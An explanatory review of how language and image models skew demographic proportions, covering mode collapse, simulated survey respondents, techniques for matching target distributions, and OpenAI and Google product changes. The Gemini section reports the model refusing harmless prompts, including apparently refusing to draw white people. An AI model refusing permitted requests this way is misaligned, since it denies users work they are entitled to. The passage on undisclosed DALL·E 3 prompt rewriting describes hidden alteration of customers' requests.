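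Describing a 70/30 split is an easy test of a model's knowledge when the prompt contains the percentages. A harder test is whether a tuned model still understands the answers it no longer gives. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) trained three models to favour one side of questions about cultural values, such as individualism against collectivism. Early in the first pass through the training data, the models already chose the trained side on nearly all new questions. With more training, they also stopped following explicit instructions to take the other side and increasingly failed to recognise which answer expressed it.

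This seems to conflict with Jang and colleagues' view that post-training leaves the knowledge intact, but the training was deliberately one-sided, and Dierking and colleagues say it isn't meant to represent released models. A small amount of extra training on recognising both sides raised recognition and obedience from near zero to over 90%, while the models mostly kept their trained default. The knowledge was probably still there but hard to reach. Some models could still argue in their own words for a position that they no longer picked from two options.

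The experiment also shows that having a narrow default is a different fault from being unable to depart from it. A model that makes every engineer a man unless the user says otherwise may still write well about a woman engineer on request. Strong one-sided training can both narrow the default and weaken the model's ability to depart from it.

### Simulated survey respondents

Surveys are a better test of a model's knowledge, because the model has to supply the percentages itself. Some researchers use language models in place of human respondents. They give the model a description of a person (a *persona*), ask a survey question, and add up the answers from many personas. This method assumes that each answer is a random draw from the answers such people would give.

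Jang and colleagues gave GPT-4o 100 questions from Pew Research Center surveys and 100 personas, each with a race, sex, age, education, income and party. They ran 100 persona-question pairs 50 times each. In 57 of the pairs the answer never changed, and in 80 a single answer came up more than 90% of the time.

Real people who share those six traits still disagree. If 60% of every group agree with a statement and each persona gives its group's most common answer, 100% of the simulated population agrees. In the same way, a model that always chooses the most common gender in a workforce of 80% men would write 1,000 out of 1,000 stories about men.

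Adding up the personas' answers gave an average distance of 0.46 from Pew's results, while asking GPT-4o once per question to estimate the whole distribution gave 0.22. Matching the personas to the people who had answered each question didn't help (0.48). Even on the 25 questions where GPT-4o's estimates were worst, they were closer to Pew's results than the personas' answers were (0.34 against 0.49). GPT-4o therefore has much more information about public opinion than its individual answers show. But 0.22 is still a large error, slightly more than the distance between a workforce of 80% men and a set of stories with no women.

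When a study needs an answer from each persona, Jang and colleagues suggest shuffling the answer options and rewording the question from call to call, which cut the distance from 0.46 to 0.36. Differences between Democratic and Republican personas also moved closer to the real ones, so the added variation wasn't just noise. The researchers don't know why the order of the options changes an answer that is otherwise fixed.

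*Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (2024) had already named this gap the "knowledge-to-simulation gap", and it has persisted in later models. In *Bias Cascade* (2026), every model tested was better at judging social effects than at reproducing them in a simulation. The best model, GLM-5.3, scored 0.85 at judging them and 0.45 at reproducing them.

*Speak vs. Know* (2026) found that a model's answers are often not a sharpened version of the distribution it describes. For a large fraction of questions, the most likely answer in the model's description differed from the most likely answer under its own answer probabilities, and sharpening can't change which answer comes first. Sharpening also can't explain the reversed majorities in van der Linden and colleagues' occupational audit. A model that correctly states the share of women among software developers may still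 write mostly about female developers.

Simulated respondents also exaggerate differences between groups. In *Tastes without distinction*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) created 60 simulated respondents for each of 9,249 real participants in a US arts survey and asked the simulated respondents which of 17 kinds of music they liked. They liked too many kinds, and the models exaggerated the links between musical taste and gender or race. Within groups, the usual error is too little variation. In one dataset in *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026), the simulated answers varied less than the human ones for 92% of outcomes, and typically had about half the spread. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) reports that studies consistently find low variance and flattened or caricatured groups.

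### Models that vary too much

Mode collapse is common but not universal. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* divides the chance that two answers from a model match by the chance that two people's answers match. The model's answers are too uniform if this ratio is above 1 and too varied if it is below 1. On three large social surveys, three of four small tuned models had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, while the fourth, Qwen3.5-2B, started close to 1.

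The clear cases of too much variety came from programming, where the researchers measured how similar the programs were in structure. The median ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64. Both Qwen models varied more than human programmers, while both of Google's Gemma models varied less. Some of the extra variety may be mistakes, because the human programs had all passed as correct solutions, while the models' programs only had to be valid Python. Even so, Qwen3.5-4B was too uniform on surveys and too varied in code, so a model's variety on one task does not reliably predict its variety on another.

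Enough fine-tuning on human answers moved the ratios towards 1 from both directions. However, Jo (2026) warns in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* that similar training can make a model lose its creative ability.

### From A and B to stories and pictures

The 70/30 test probably overstates how narrow a model's defaults are. A request for a story about an engineer doesn't mention proportions, and GPT-4o's preference for A was much weaker when the prompt didn't mention them. In the animal stories that Finkley and colleagues collected, GPT-4o's output was heavily skewed but still varied.

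Random sampling can also affect a story at more points than a one-letter answer, which depends on a single draw. The setting or the first name, for example, can vary before the text fixes anyone's gender. Jang and colleagues asked four small tuned models open questions, 200 times each. On occupation, Llama 3.1 8B's answers were as varied as 46 equally common ones, and Qwen2.5 7B's were as varied as two. The first figure is probably inflated, because the count treats different wordings of the same job as different answers.

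Some evidence suggests that models that are narrow in abstract choices are also narrow in their writing. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) found that base models did better than tuned ones at generating random numbers, at games that reward unpredictability and at original creative writing. But a model's writing can be varied in one way and narrow in another. In the stories that Karouzos and colleagues studied, Think's vocabulary became more varied than the base model's while the meanings became more alike. Similarly, a model could repeat one plot with an even mix of men and women, or invent many plots that are all about men, so the mix of characters has to be measured by counting them.

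The abstract tests do show that writing a target into the prompt is unreliable. If a developer tells a model in every request to make 20% of its engineers women, it may still produce no women at all. *String Seed of Thought* (2025) proposes prompting the model to write a random string and derive its choice from that string. *Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that the strings repeat the same patterns, which skews the results.

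These experiments provide very little evidence about image generators. A diffusion model gets its randomness from the starting noise, and guidance is a better-supported explanation for its narrow output. The visual tasks in Zheng and colleagues' study asked models to choose between things in a picture, not to generate pictures. The sampling problem could still affect an image product in which a language model rewrites the user's request first. If that model adds "a man" or "a woman" to the prompt, the picture will reflect that choice.

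## Experiments on making output match a chosen distribution

Models can often describe a distribution more accurately than they can sample from it, so developers can either train a model until its samples match the distribution or have ordinary software do the sampling. Researchers have tried both methods, with real-world proportions and equal splits as targets. They have found it fairly easy to control short answers but much harder to control stories.

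### Training towards a stated target

In *Controlling Distributional Bias in Multi-Round LLM Generation via KL-Optimized Fine-Tuning* (2026), Jiang, Keleg and colleagues trained four small open models to output each gender at a specified rate. They used 25 UK and 14 US occupations, and trained separate versions to match the real gender shares and to produce an even split.

Their method puts a marker token, such as 0 for a man or 1 for a woman, before each answer. When someone sends a request, the software draws a marker according to the model's probabilities, and the model then writes an answer to go with it. Training adjusts the marker probabilities by minimising the KL divergence

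$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{target}\,\|\,\text{model}) = \sum_a \text{target}(a)\,\log\frac{\text{target}(a)}{\text{model}(a)}$$

This divergence grows without limit as the model's share of any group in the target approaches zero. The penalty in preference tuning measures the divergence in the opposite direction, so removing every woman from a mix of 80% men gives a penalty of only 0.22. A second loss, Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), links the text to its marker. It scores single answers as desirable or undesirable instead of comparing pairs.

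The main test used 100 differently worded prompts per occupation to ask directly for a worker's gender. Women are 21% of US software developers, but the untuned model made only 8% of its software developers women. Ordinary instruction tuning on example answers in the real proportions lowered the figure to 2%, and DPO lowered it to 0%. The new method reduced this kind of skew.

The table gives the average distance from the target across the four models and both countries. With two genders, the paper's error measure equals total-variation distance.

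| Method | Real shares | Even split |
|---|---|---|
| No tuning | 0.19 | 0.31 |
| Prompt states the percentages | 0.23 | 0.30 |
| Prompt says to follow real-world statistics | 0.27 | – |
| Instruction tuning on examples in the target proportions | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| DPO | 0.18 | 0.50 |
| KL-optimised fine-tuning | 0.10 | 0.07 |

Prompting did not reduce the error on average, and it increased the error when the target was the real shares. For an even split, plain instruction tuning did as well as the new method, and both came close to the error of about 0.04 that a perfect sampler would show by chance with 100 answers per occupation. The new method did better on the real shares, which differ between occupations. Instruction tuning has to infer each share from individual examples, whereas the new method's KL loss supplies the whole distribution at every step.

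DPO's 0.50 means that every worker in an occupation got the same gender. The theory of preference tuning doesn't predict this, because with an even target, half the preference pairs favour each gender and the optimum would keep the starting mix. The collapse probably comes from unstable training, since replacing KTO with DPO inside the new method also gave erratic results.

The average error for race, measured against an even split among five groups, looks similar at 0.10 but is more serious. The measure averages over groups, so with five groups, multiplying it by 2.5 gives the total-variation distance. That distance is 0.24, still far below the untuned models' 0.60.

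#### Occupations outside the training data

To see whether the models had just memorised a list, Jiang and colleagues trained them on the UK occupations and tested them on the US ones. The average error was 0.09 for both real and even targets, compared with 0.15 and 0.13 respectively for instruction tuning. But instruction tuning did better on even targets for both Llama models.

An even split should carry over easily to new occupations because the target is always the same. The result for real shares is more interesting. The training data didn't give the share for a new occupation, so the models must have drawn on what they already knew about it, or about similar occupations in the UK list. Training can therefore narrow the gap between describing a distribution and sampling from it, at least for one-word answers.

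#### Stories

KL-optimised fine-tuning failed to control gender in stories about a day in a worker's life, the task most relevant here. When the target was real-world gender shares, the average error was 0.26 after fine-tuning and 0.24 without any tuning. When the target was an even split, it was 0.34 in both cases. No other method controlled gender reliably either. KL-optimised fine-tuning did shift the mood of stories towards an even mix of positive, negative and neutral, lowering that error from 0.35 to 0.22.

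Jiang and colleagues suggest that a model's associations between gender and occupation become harder to override as the text gets longer. It's also possible that the marker doesn't control the character's gender in a story. In their short task, answers follow the marker closely, but this doesn't establish that longer text does too.

The side effects seem small. For the larger Qwen model, accuracy on school maths fell from 81.4% to 81.1%, and the score for following instructions fell from 67.6% to 65.2%. Accuracy on a general-knowledge test stayed at 27%, but guessing on its four-option questions would score about 25%, so the test could hardly have shown a decline. The method requires access to the model's weights, which customers of most commercial models don't have.

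Having a model sample a label before writing can change its stories if it learns to do so early enough. In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) put tags for features such as topic, location and characters before passages in the initial training data. During instruction tuning, the models learned to write responses that fit the tags. The researchers excluded nearly all the tags from the training loss at this stage to preserve the variety the models had already learned. At run time, the model generates tags and then a story that fits them.

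In the largest model, with 2.5 billion parameters, the method closed about 85% of the gap in story variety between the base model and one with standard instruction tuning. Average accuracy on knowledge and reasoning tests was almost identical (62.3% and 62.4%). Adding the tags only at the instruction-tuning stage recovered much less variety, so a developer would have to retrain a finished model to get the full benefit. The method also preserves the proportions of the initial training data, whatever they are, so a developer who wants a different share of women would still have to change the probabilities of the tags.

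### Asking for several answers with probabilities

Zhang and colleagues propose Verbalized Sampling, a remedy for typicality bias that requires no training. The prompt asks for five possible responses, each with a numerical probability. They reason that a narrow model gives the most typical reply to any request, but the most typical reply to a request for a distribution contains varied responses. An application that needs a single response can draw one from the list.

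The rule for drawing a story from the list affects how often women appear. Suppose the list contains three stories about male engineers, with a total probability of 0.8, and two about female engineers, with a probability of 0.1 each. Drawing by the stated probabilities makes 20% of the engineers women, while giving every story an equal chance makes it 40%. Zhang and colleagues used both rules when they simulated people deciding how much to donate to a charity. With Verbalized Sampling, GPT-4.1's simulated donations resembled the human ones about as closely as those of a small model trained on human conversations.

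For creative writing, the researchers collected 30 responses per prompt and scored their variety from 0 to 100 by how much they differed in meaning.

| | One response at a time | Plain list of five | Five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Stories | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Jokes | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |

Most of the gain in variety comes from asking the model for a list. For stories, however, nearly all the improvement came from also asking for probabilities. On a four-point scale of dissimilarity, human raters scored stories 2.74 without a list, 2.76 with a list, and 3.06 with a list and probabilities. Writing quality fell slightly for smaller models, while larger models gained more variety and lost less quality.

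Verbalized Sampling also recovered some of the variety that post-training had suppressed. For one family of models, the base version scored 45.4 for variety in poems. After preference tuning, the model kept 24% of that variety with ordinary prompting and 67% with Verbalized Sampling.

Output can become more varied without matching the correct proportions. Zhang and colleagues come closest to testing proportions when they ask Claude 4 Sonnet to name a US state. Ordinary prompting produced California 95% of the time. The probabilities from Verbalized Sampling, averaged over ten trials, closely matched how often each state's name appears in a large body of training text. But text frequencies can differ from real-world base rates. Women were scarcer in the training text that Thaler and colleagues examined than in the workforce, so a model that matched that text perfectly would still produce too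 few women. Another version of the Verbalized Sampling prompt, which asks only for responses with a probability below 0.10, increases variety further by deliberately moving away from the distribution.

Jang and colleagues note that their prompt, which asks the model to describe a distribution, has the same structure as Verbalized Sampling. Their survey test therefore gives a rough idea of how accurate Verbalized Sampling is. GPT-4o's stated distributions were more accurate than its individual answers, but not accurate enough for a strict target.

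#### Do the probabilities help?

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, compared Verbalized Sampling with a prompt that only asks for all the answers the model can think of. Their measure adds up the quality scores of the distinct answers and divides by the highest possible total for that number of answers. On open-ended questions with 50 answers each, GPT-4o scored 11.0% with the plain list and 8.7% when it also had to give probabilities. Llama 3.1 8B scored 10.0% and 9.2%. With instructions modelled on the original Verbalized Sampling prompt, asking for probabilities made almost no difference to either model's score.

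This conflicts with the advantage Zhang and colleagues found, but the tests differ. Liu and colleagues asked for every possible answer instead of five, and their measure rewards quality as well as variety but ignores proportions. A plain list has no weights, so software can't use it to make 20% of engineers women unless the list happens to contain the right mix.

Requesting a long list also lowers the quality of the answers. For a randomly chosen model, average quality was 4.9 out of 10 when the prompt requested one answer and 3.7 when it requested all of them. On another set of questions, the answers shrank to about a third of their length. Within a list, quality declined from start to end. If a model tends to list stories about typical engineers first and stories about women last, drawing from the list could give the right number of women but put them in the weaker stories. None of these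 experiments tested whether this happens.

### Separating variety from closeness to the starting model

Preference tuning uses one setting, β, for two jobs: keeping the output varied and keeping it close to the starting model. Soft Preference Learning, from Slocum and colleagues, gives each job its own setting. Training maximises

$$\text{average reward} + \lambda H(\pi) - \beta H(\pi, \pi_{\text{start}})$$

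where H(π) is the entropy of the output. H(π, π_start) is the *cross-entropy*, which is high when the model gives answers that the starting model would find unlikely. With *p* again the share of raters who prefer an answer, its optimal probability is proportional to

$$\pi_{\text{start}}(y)^{\beta/\lambda}\, p^{1/\lambda}$$

Standard preference tuning is the case λ = β. Increasing λ lowers the power to which the formula raises raters' preferences, and at λ = 1 the formula uses them in their actual proportions. But a higher λ also flattens the starting distribution, as this table for β = 0.1 shows.

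| λ/β | Answer that 80% of raters prefer, from an even start | Men, starting from 80%, if raters don't care about gender |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9999% | 80% |
| 2 | 99.9% | 67% |
| 5 | 94% | 57% |
| 10 | 80% | 53% |

So the setting that represents raters' opinions proportionally would bring engineers close to parity, even if the starting model matched the real share. It could restore the real share only by cancelling an earlier distortion of the right size. For example, if typicality bias had squared the starting probabilities, turning 80/20 into 94/6, a ratio of 2 would bring them back to 80/20. Nobody knows the size of the distortion in advance, and it may differ between occupations.

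The experiments by Slocum and colleagues measured variety in general. They trained versions of Mistral 7B on human preference data and compared them on every pairing of three quality measures with three variety measures. Soft Preference Learning gave a better trade-off between quality and variety than DPO at a raised temperature in all nine comparisons. In six of them, it also beat every other sampling method they tried. In the two-sentence stories about a doctor, doubling λ relative to β produced more varied names and relationships. Raising DPO's temperature to 1.4 also added variety, but some stories broke down into nonsense.

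Greater variety still lowered quality eventually, and the best results came from settings between standard tuning and full proportionality, possibly because full proportionality also reproduces raters' errors. On hard school maths problems with 128 attempts each, Soft Preference Learning solved 10% more than DPO because it tried more approaches. DPO did best on easy and medium problems. The more varied models did worse on a single attempt, so someone who asks for only one answer is less likely to get a correct one and doesn't see the variety.

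### Fine-tuning on samples from the target

A more direct approach is to train on many examples drawn from the desired distribution. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* gives a theoretical reason to expect this to work. Let the *collision probability* C be the chance that two independent answers match. If *p* is the target distribution and *q* the model's, the paper proves that

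$$|C(p) - C(q)| \le \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)}$$

Supervised fine-tuning reduces the divergence on the right. With enough data, the model's variety must therefore approach the target's, whether its output starts out too uniform or too varied.

In the paper's survey and programming tests, the models approached the human level from both above and below. On the surveys, with more than about 3,000 training examples, the median ratio of the model's collision probability to the human one was between 0.9 and 1.1 for all 12 combinations of model and survey.

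Training on a small dataset can make the match worse. Qwen3.5-2B began with the ratio closest to 1, but with few examples its ratio rose to 2.2 on one survey before larger datasets brought it back down. This is partly due to chance. If 80% of a workforce's engineers are men, a random sample of ten has an 11% chance of containing no women, and a model that fits such a sample closely will leave women out too.

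Like entropy, collision probability doesn't depend on which group is larger, so output can match the target's variety and still have the wrong proportions. Fine-tuning also reproduces whatever its examples contain, so a developer who wants 20% of the engineers in stories to be women would need thousands of good stories with that mix. Jiang and colleagues got disappointing results with stories, which is a reason to test the generated stories instead of assuming that success with short answers carries over.

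### Drawing the trait outside the model

The simplest way to get the proportions right in, say, 1,000 stories about an engineer is to draw each engineer's characteristics outside the model.

1. The developer chooses a distribution and records its source, such as 20% women to approximate the US engineering workforce.
2. For each request that leaves gender open, an ordinary program draws a random number between 0 and 1. Below 0.2, the engineer is a woman.
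3. The program adds the result to the prompt: "Write a short story about an engineer. The engineer is a woman."
4. After the model writes the story, the program checks that the character has the assigned gender. If not, it asks for another story with the *same* gender.

Drawing a new gender after a failure would bias the result. If 10% of the stories about women failed the check and none of those about men did, redrawing would leave about 184 women instead of 200.

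Independent draws give about 200 women in 1,000 stories, plus or minus 25. A developer who produces all the stories in one batch can get exactly 200 by shuffling a list of 800 "man" and 200 "woman" labels and assigning one to each story. A chatbot writes for separate users who don't share a batch, so independent draws are the natural choice.

As long as the model follows the prompt, this removes the sampling problem, and temperature, typicality bias and the order of names no longer affect the count. It works with closed models, requires almost no extra resources, and can produce real-world proportions, parity or anything in between. It can also work with image generators, since Stable Diffusion nearly always depicted the gender stated in a caption.

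Matching several traits at once requires their joint distribution. If 20% of engineers are women and 30% are over 50, drawing sex and age separately would make 6% of the generated engineers women over 50, even if the true figure were 3%. Published tables often omit rates for such combinations, especially for small groups.

#### Stereotypes within the stories

A model can write about exactly the right number of women engineers and still stereotype them. If 90% of the women but only 10% of the men got a plot about balancing work and family, the stories would exaggerate how women and men differ. The stories can also be nearly identical. In one example from Zhang and colleagues, three stories generated from the same opening all began with a woman called Elara vanishing and leaving her side of the bed cold.

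Specifying a trait may even encourage stereotypes. Jang and colleagues suggest that stereotyping made their simulated respondents do slightly worse when matched to the real ones, although the small difference could be due to chance. Ma and colleagues found clearer evidence in the form of exaggerated musical tastes.

An audit of this design should therefore examine the stories as well as count the characters. *Who Gets Unmasked?* (2026) offers some suitable measures. It studies diffusion language models, which generate text by filling in a fully masked passage, and plants a gender for the main character of occupational stories. It measures how far the characters' genders are from an even split, how many stories keep the planted gender, and how many remark on it as unusual. The last measure would catch a story that keeps its main character a woman but repeatedly mentions how rare women engineers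 are.

A developer could also randomly choose the plot, setting and personality outside the model. That would remove the link between gender and plot, but each of these choices would need its own distribution, and no labour statistics cover how often a story about an engineer should be about family.

#### Which number to enter

The program in step 2 works equally well with any percentage, so the developer still has to choose between parity and a real share. A real share depends on the reference population. A story about a chemical engineer, or one set in a 1950s design office, needs a different figure from the 20% in step 1, so a single stored percentage per occupation would be wrong for some requests even if the developer chose to match reality.

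## What developers have changed in released products, and what went wrong

In 2022, companies began changing the demographics of the people their products generate when a prompt doesn't specify them. OpenAI's first announced target for its images was neither the makeup of a real workforce nor an even split between men and women.

### OpenAI's change to DALL·E 2

OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* announced a new technique for prompts that describe a person without giving a race or gender, such as "firefighter". The company wanted its images to "more accurately reflect the diversity of the world's population". About half of the world's people are women, but firefighters in most countries are overwhelmingly men, so a generator that met this goal would be much further from the real occupation than one that drew mostly men. OpenAI described the change as an improvement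 in accuracy, but for any particular job, the world's population is a target the company chose.

OpenAI said it applied the technique "at the system level", which suggests that it changed something around the image model rather than the model itself. The only result it published was that users were 12 times more likely to say the images included people of diverse backgrounds. If that compares two percentages, at most about 8% of users said so before the change, since 12 times anything higher would exceed 100%. The share afterwards could be anywhere from a few per cent to nearly everyone. Because the question was about diversity, the answers can't show whether the proportions in the images were right by any standard.

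OpenAI had caused part of the skew itself by filtering explicit images out of DALL·E 2's training data. *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* reports that this filtering created or amplified biases towards certain demographics. Women appeared disproportionately often in the sexual images that the filters removed, so they became scarcer in the remaining data. OpenAI's correction aimed only to make the filtered model no more biased than an unfiltered one would have been. The correction's baseline was the original training data, while the firefighter change used the world's population.

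### How prompt rewriting works

In OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), the company described its next method in much more detail. (A system card is a developer's public account of a product's risks and tests.) DALL·E 3 ran inside ChatGPT, and a request for a picture went through three steps:

1. The user typed something short, such as "A portrait of a veterinarian".
2. GPT-4, the language model behind ChatGPT, rewrote it as a longer description. It followed standing instructions from OpenAI, known as a *system prompt*, and could add a gender and an ethnic background.
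3. DALL·E 3 drew the longer description.

Rewriting can guarantee that a prompt mentions a gender, but not that each gender comes up at a set rate, because a language model picks the traits here rather than a random number generator.

DALL-E 3's system prompt didn't ask for particular proportions. The Decoder's *DALL-E 3's system prompt reveals OpenAI's rules for generative image AI* quotes a version with the rule that "all of a given OCCUPATION should not be the same gender or race". Suppose someone asks for four pictures of an engineer and 20% of real engineers are women. Four independent draws at the base rate would all be men 41% of the time, which breaks the rule. If the software redrew every set that had only one gender, women would make up 34% of the engineers. Even one woman in every set, the fewest the rule allows, gives 25%. A ban on uniform sets therefore pushes small minorities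 above their real share. The rule can't be applied across single pictures requested by separate users, because GPT-4 has no access to what it chose for anyone else.

OpenAI added these instructions after a trial with early users produced images of mostly white, young and female people. It wrote that it had "consciously chosen" to portray more diverse groups when the user hadn't specified who was in them. It conceded that the result might not match the population of "every, or even any, specific culture or geographic region".

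OpenAI scored several set-ups on how well they rewrote prompts by its own standards. The scores are meaningful only relative to each other. The original instructions scored 60.8 and the improved ones 64.0. Adding a second language model to revise the prompt again raised the score to as much as 77.1, but OpenAI launched with the 64.0 version because the second step made the system slower and more complex. The released product therefore had about a fifth of the largest improvement OpenAI achieved in testing.

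#### Rewriting where it doesn't belong

Early versions also added people to prompts that didn't need them. One request was for tiny potato kings overlooking a kingdom of potato farms. Although the scene had no people, the system followed its instruction to specify people's backgrounds, and a rewritten version added a middle-aged Filipino man with curly dark hair and a young white woman with freckles alongside the potato citizens.

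Added words can also change more than the person they describe. Adding "Japanese" to a description of an elderly man reading a newspaper in a park also changed the blurred background. In a concert scene with a guitarist and a violinist, calling the guitarist Asian made the violinist look Asian too, though calling him African did not make her look African. The pictures might therefore not have the intended mix even if the rewritten prompts match it exactly.

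Some developers who paid for direct access to DALL·E 3 didn't know that OpenAI was rewriting their prompts. One of them, who had discovered it by accident, wanted OpenAI to publicise the rewriting so that customers could decide whether to use it, according to a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Why is Dalle3 API prompt re-write is overly focused on ethnicity?* Another user replied that customers who disliked the images could already switch to a different service. They could, but a customer who sees an unexpected ethnicity in a picture can't tell whether the image model or a hidden edit to the prompt caused it.

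### Gemini in February 2024

In early February 2024, Google gave its Gemini app the ability to generate pictures of people, using the Imagen 2 image model. Gizmodo's *Google Says It Got It Wrong Over Its AI Imagery* (2024) reports that within three weeks, users were sharing pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and complaining that the app seemed to refuse to draw white people. Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'* reports that Google suspended the generation of all images of people and published an explanation the next day.

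In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024), Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president at Google, described two faults. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, because users worldwide who ask for football players probably don't want players of only one ethnicity. But the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also become far more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless prompts that it wrongly treated as sensitive. Raghavan said Google had not meant Gemini to refuse pictures of any group.

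Two prompts illustrate the first fault. "A German soldier in 1943" refers to a specific historical group that was overwhelmingly white and male, while "a doctor" gives only an occupation, so a range of people is a reasonable answer. A rule that adds variety whenever the user hasn't mentioned race treats both prompts the same way. To distinguish them, the software needs information about who served in the German army.

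Many requests fall between these two. "A doctor in Japan" largely settles ethnicity but leaves gender open, so the software has to decide for each trait separately. A user can also state the trait outright, as in Raghavan's example of "a white veterinarian with a dog". He said the user should "absolutely" get what they asked for. Refusing that request is a failure to follow instructions, which a better estimate of the base rate wouldn't fix.

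Raghavan didn't say whether the tuning worked by rewriting prompts, further training or both. Rewriting prompts went wrong in this way in DALL·E 3, but that isn't evidence that it did so in Gemini.

#### How often it happened

The screenshots prove that Gemini could produce these images, and Raghavan's account explains how, but neither shows how often it happened, and Google published no count. People are more likely to share an absurd picture than an ordinary one, and many users went looking for absurd ones once the story had spread. If an app made a million pictures of people a day and one in a thousand was wrong in this way, it would produce 1,000 embarrassing pictures daily, more than enough for a scandal. A product that failed on every historical prompt could have caused the same headlines.

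OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), published a year after Gemini's suspension, describes a test with prompts such as "the founding fathers", where context determines what the people should look like. DALL·E 3 produced the expected attributes 92% of the time, so it still failed on 8% of these images long after its launch. The image generator built into GPT-4o succeeded 97% of the time. OpenAI didn't give the number of prompts or say how often real users ask for such scenes, so the number of bad pictures can't be calculated from these rates.

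#### The return

Images of people came back about six months later. In late August 2024, Google announced in *New in Gemini* that a newer model, Imagen 3, would reach the app within days. SiliconANGLE (2024) reported that Google had improved its testing of pictures of people. Google still barred photorealistic pictures of identifiable individuals and any depictions of minors. Dave Citron, a product director, warned that not every image would be perfect.

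Google's technical report, *Imagen 3* (2024), compares the new model with Imagen 2, the model behind the failed launch. Testers generated 100 images for each of 140 professions and classified the people by apparent gender, age and skin tone. Imagen 2 produced women in 30% of the images where the gender was clear. Of the people it generated, 71% had one of the three lightest tones on a ten-point scale, and none had either of the two darkest. Imagen 2 on its own therefore leaned towards light-skinned men, the opposite of the problem that made Gemini notorious. Gemini's excess variety most likely came from the tuning that Google added for the app, so an audit of Imagen 2 alone would have missed it.

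Imagen 3 moved modestly in the other direction, to 36% women and 59% in the lightest skin tone group. The share with the two darkest tones rose from zero to 0.3%. For historical scenes, testers looked for mismatches with groups defined by history or culture and, according to the report, found that the model "matched user expected behavior". The report gives no score or list of prompts for this test, although such mismatches had led Google to suspend the feature.

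### The targets and figures that companies publish

Google and OpenAI have both tested how varied their images are when the prompt doesn't describe the person. Each row of the table comes from one company's tests, so the Google rows can't be compared directly with the OpenAI rows.

| Model | Women | Prompts that gave only one gender | White, or lightest skin tones |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 (OpenAI) | 14% | 65% | 90% |
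| GPT-4o image generation (OpenAI) | 21% | 54% | 67% |
| Imagen 2 (Google) | 33% | 50% | 69% |
| Imagen 3 (Google) | 38% | 15% | 64% |

(OpenAI's figures are for pictures of one person. Google's come from a different set of prompts from the 140 professions, which is why the shares differ slightly.)

Variety can increase a lot with little change in overall proportions. Between the two Google models, the share of prompts that always gave the same gender fell by more than two-thirds, while the overall share of women rose by only five points. One woman among many men is enough to take a prompt out of the third column. Still, Google had a good reason to count uniform prompts. If half the test prompts were for stereotypically male jobs and half for female ones, a model that drew only male engineers and only female nurses would score a perfect 50% overall. According to the report, the aim is for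 images to reflect that "anyone can be a doctor or a nurse".

OpenAI's results are harder to reconcile with its earlier account. In 2023 it said the people DALL·E 3 drew by default were mostly white, young and female. In the 2025 test, when the same product was asked for individuals, 86% of them were men and no measurable share were Black. The prompts may explain the difference in gender, since the early impression came partly from pictures that trial users chose to request, while the later test used prompts such as "a doctor". The race figures are more surprising, because the rewriting instructions were supposed to prevent this. Either the instructions had little effect on pictures of one person or OpenAI had changed them by then.

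The newer GPT-4o image generator still produced little variety. OpenAI ran each prompt 20 times, and for 54% of the prompts about individuals, all 20 images showed the same gender. If a prompt produced women 20% of the time, all 20 images would show men only about 1% of the time. The average entropy for gender was 0.27 bits, equivalent to a 95 to 5 split and within the range that van der Linden and colleagues found for most text models.

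In pictures of groups, such as three construction workers, the entropy was 0.95 bits and 44% of the people were women. Some increase in variety is inevitable when a picture has more people in it, and the prompts were different. But the contrast also fits Jang and colleagues' finding that GPT-4o balances a list better than separate answers, since a picture of three workers is effectively a short list.

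#### What OpenAI is aiming for

OpenAI wrote in the GPT-4o addendum that unspecified details should reflect context and "a relevant range of possibilities", and that a model shouldn't always default to the most common group. OpenAI didn't choose between real proportions and parity, and it said explicitly that its data don't imply a single correct balance. If a user specifies someone's attributes, such as asking for a Black Viking, the model should follow the request even when the result is historically inaccurate.

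The addendum also cites OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document about how its models should behave, for the broader aim of giving users creative freedom while minimising harm. That aim is too general to determine a doctor's gender when the user hasn't specified it.

In practice, OpenAI's measures favour parity. Its main measures of progress on gender were entropy and the share of prompts with mixed results, and both improve as variety increases. If women make up 20% of an occupation, raising entropy from 0.27 to 0.72 bits brings the images closer to reality, and raising it further moves them away. OpenAI said it didn't expect an even split, but neither measure shows how much variety is enough.

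Its long-term goal is to adapt the people in an image to the user's location. That would only partly determine the reference population. If a user in India asks for a doctor, the images could still match the gender mix of Indian doctors or that of India's whole population, which differ.

#### Less detail in later cards

Companies have published less about this since 2025. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) and *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* contain detailed tests of whether the product blocks forbidden images. The second gives results for nine categories of harm, including hate and extremism, to a tenth of a percentage point or better. Neither has figures on the gender or race of the people depicted when the user doesn't specify it.

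Google's cards are similar. Google DeepMind's *Imagen 4 Model Card* (2025) reports that specialist teams tested the model for "representation" but doesn't give the results. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Image Model Card* (2025), for Nano Banana Pro, and *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026), for Nano Banana 2, both list "historically accurate scenes" among the models' uses, but neither reports a test of whether the models depict people with historical accuracy. The companies may well run such tests and keep the results private, but outsiders can't tell from these cards whether the defaults have improved since 2024 or in which direction they now err.

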